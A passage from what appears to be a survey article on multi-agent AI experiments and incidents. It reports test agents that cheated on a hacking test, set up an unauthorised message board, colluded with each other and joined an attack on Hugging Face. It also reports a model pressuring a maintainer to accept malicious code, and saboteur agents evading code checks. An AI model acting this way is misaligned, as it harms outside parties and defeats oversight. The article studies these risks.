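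Software enforces contracts in most of the earlier experiments, but ordinary commerce has no exact equivalent. Some platforms hold a payment until a third agent, called an evaluator, confirms that the seller has delivered. This works only if the evaluator is honest and competent. The developers of one proposed standard counted more than $3 million in payments between agents on a single platform without this protection, though nobody has audited the figure.

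Penalties also work differently outside games. A contract in a game takes points from an agent that breaks it, and the agent has been instructed to care about points. In the real world, the fine would fall on the person or company that owns the agent. It would influence the agent only if the owner changed the agent's instructions or the agent already cared about the owner's losses.

Mao and colleagues emphasise a problem that even perfect authorisation would not solve. Thousands of agents built on similar models may react to the same news by selling the same asset, which could crash the market even if every agent stays within its owner's limits.

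### From one simulation to another

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether training in one game changes behaviour in another. They used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, teammates speak in turn and then decide their team's move by majority vote. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Scores are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10.

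The researchers had Kimi-K2, a large model, play thousands of games and argue for cooperation. They discarded the arguments that called for retaliation, kept those that appealed to the common good, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on them. One trained agent among four ordinary copies raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in versions of the game with unfamiliar stories. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not give reasons, the rate was only 38%, so most of the effect came from persuasion.

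Next, they placed the trained model in Sugarscape without further training. In this simulation, 100 agents move around a grid and gather sugar and spice. They need both to survive, but half use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster, so they benefit from trading. After two agents agree on a trade, either can still break it. The researchers compared a population of trained agents with an untrained one, and gave both the same instructions to act as exploiters.

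| | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Encounters that ended in a completed trade** | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| **Deaths from old age instead of starvation** | 13% | 85% |
| **Average lifespan in time steps** | 44.3 | 72.4 |

This is a large effect, but all 100 agents in the second population were trained, so it shows that trained agents trade well with each other. It does not show that one agent can win over its teammates.

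Hsing and colleagues studied that kind of spread in other Sugarscape populations by mixing trained agents that had altruistic instructions with untrained, neutral ones. Encounters between the two types led to a trade 76% to 83% of the time. But untrained agents hardly changed how they treated one another. They completed 34.8% of possible trades when there were no trained agents and 38.2% when half the population was trained. The half-trained population showed a clear improvement only late in the simulation, to 55.3%.

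The trained agents in the main comparison also disregarded their prompt, which told them to exploit others. Their trading partners benefited, but an owner who wants an agent to bargain hard might see this as a fault. The method can also spread defection. When the researchers trained an agent to argue against cooperation and placed it among Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

Sugarscape differs from the Red-Black Game in many ways, but choosing whether to keep or break a trade is still much like a prisoner's dilemma. Hsing and colleagues therefore also ran a public goods game, which had no vote and no simple choice between cooperating and defecting. Untrained agents' contributions rose from 58.5% to 73.4% as the number of trained agents grew from zero to four. This result makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise one type of game.

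Applying these results to deployed agents would be a much bigger step. Both simulations have fixed actions, a reliable record of what happened and agents that cannot leave. A deployed agent has an owner, tools and private information, and may meet agents designed to cheat it. Hsing and colleagues say it is unclear whether their agents' arguments would still work over longer periods or against strategic deception. To test this directly, researchers could rank several models in a game, record that ranking as a prediction, and then check whether logs of the models' real work give the same ranking.

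### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents created consent rules of their own. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended each to work alone. Many could not complete their tasks in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this activity concerned ways to cheat on the test. Roughly 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

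The agents divided up work and developed rules for shared resources. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to use it without permission. It announced a countdown for vetoes, received none, and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

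This rule treats silence as consent, whereas the permission rules in the earlier experiments require an explicit yes. It works only if others have time to object. Another agent announced a riskier plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Suppose ten agents each check the board once every ten minutes, at random times. The chance that at least one of them sees the plan in time is

1 − (1 − 40/600)^10 ≈ 50%,

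and that agent must still understand the plan and reply. With so short a window, the right to veto means very little.

The agents also had to deal with forged messages, since anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 had published keys and they had sent 429 signed messages. Several agents checked the signatures, but one appears to have followed a signed message without checking it. A valid signature showed only that the sender was the agent that had first claimed the name, and did not give that agent authority over anyone else's property.

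Hugging Face and OpenAI had no say under any of these rules. Approvals given under the rules could also make misconduct look acceptable. The version of the report on the website of METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, describes an agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. One of the other AI agents that the investigators used to help analyse the records suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying because agents on the message board had approved it.

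### Giving up a score for the group

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test but could inform the others. Some recruited volunteers, especially among agents with little time left, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result could help hundreds of others. The volunteer cited fairness in its reasoning and seems to have gone ahead. But the agent that had first proposed a certain type of experiment dropped its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed too high.

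A small game could represent this decision. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing and can give it up to raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. The others can then expect three more passes in total, while the agent loses 0.05 expected passes. An agent that cares only about its own result should still refuse. Repeating the game does not change this, because the agent's run ends with the experiment. Its continuation probability is zero, so nobody can return the favor later.

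The volunteers therefore either cared about something besides their own score or thought they had no score left to lose. Many believed that an earlier shortcut had disqualified them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the volunteers were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test, so they may have given up much more than they realised. Their consent rested on a false belief, although the recruiters seem to have shared it rather than lied.

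Several things could explain why the agents were so willing to help. METR notes that they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations. Anderson reports that OpenAI considers such training an important cause. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, also suggests that models are too eager to please and have read many human stories of self-sacrifice.

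Small games would help separate these explanations. Researchers could tell an agent its chance of success and vary whether a request comes from an equal or a coordinator, whether it includes pressure, and whether the agent has made a promise. If agents gave up a good chance as readily as a poor one, for example, the belief that they had nothing to lose would not explain their behaviour.

The same games would not have shown how the incident began. Their rules normally specify who can talk to whom, what each player can do and how the game is scored. At OpenAI, agents found the channel themselves, recruited others, invented rules and attacked a company outside the test. A researcher who listed the permitted moves in advance would have excluded the most important ones. A game with a few players would also have given little idea of how quickly the attack spread. Over 90% of the agents active on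 the board during its main phase joined in.

The account of the incident has its own weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the agents involved were copies of that model. They found errors in its analysis and expect that others remain. They also had no comparison group of similar agents without a message board, so they cannot tell from the records exactly how much the agents influenced one another.

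Another recent incident looks more like the signing game. Outsiders can change the code of a public software project only with its maintainers' permission. Anderson describes an August 2026 announcement in which the UK's AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured a real maintainer during a cybersecurity test to try to get malicious code accepted. The signer was a person, and a wrong decision would have harmed mainly the software's users.

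### Testbeds with more freedom

Some experiments try to capture more of this complexity in a setting that researchers can observe. In Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, 12 agents with their own computers, internet access, lasting memory and a group chat worked together on a video game. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur. Saboteurs had to slip a reference to eggs into the game without getting caught. The group could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next day.

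The freedom produced tactics that a list of moves would probably have left out. The other agents wrote programs that searched new code for words related to eggs, so Claude Opus 4.6 drew an egg shape instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got a reference past the group. Both succeeded on their second try, after seeing earlier attempts fail.

The votes were less reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to see the word "egg" in the blank spaces of its code. All the other agents agreed and voted GPT-5 out, although it was never a saboteur. Their unanimous vote was not strong evidence, because they were following one mistaken accusation instead of judging independently.

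The models are hard to rank from this experiment because Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled the saboteur role, while other models got more than one attempt at it. Tekofsky also found that incompetence could look like sabotage, as when Gemini 2.5 fumbled a code review. In a simple game, researchers could give every model the same number of turns in each role and repeat the test hundreds of times.

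*Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a more systematic test planned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Agents from around the world would compete for prizes in an "Arena". Each agent would receive a task and a security policy, such as a ban on revealing certain data, and then deal with other agents. It would get one score for completing the task and another for keeping to the policy, which would expose an agent that protects its data by refusing to do anything useful. Some entrants would act as red teams, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice seeking a partner to build the Arena, the launch was due in the third quarter of 2026.

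Real opponents with money at stake should find weaknesses that a researcher's fixed script would miss, but they make the scores harder to interpret. Suppose an agent follows its policy in 95% of sessions in spring and 85% in summer. The agent may have become less secure, the red teams may have improved, or the tasks may have changed, since ARIA may add or retire challenges every quarter. ARIA intends to enter a basic agent and a basic red team of its own. If it left both unchanged, their results would help show what caused the drop.
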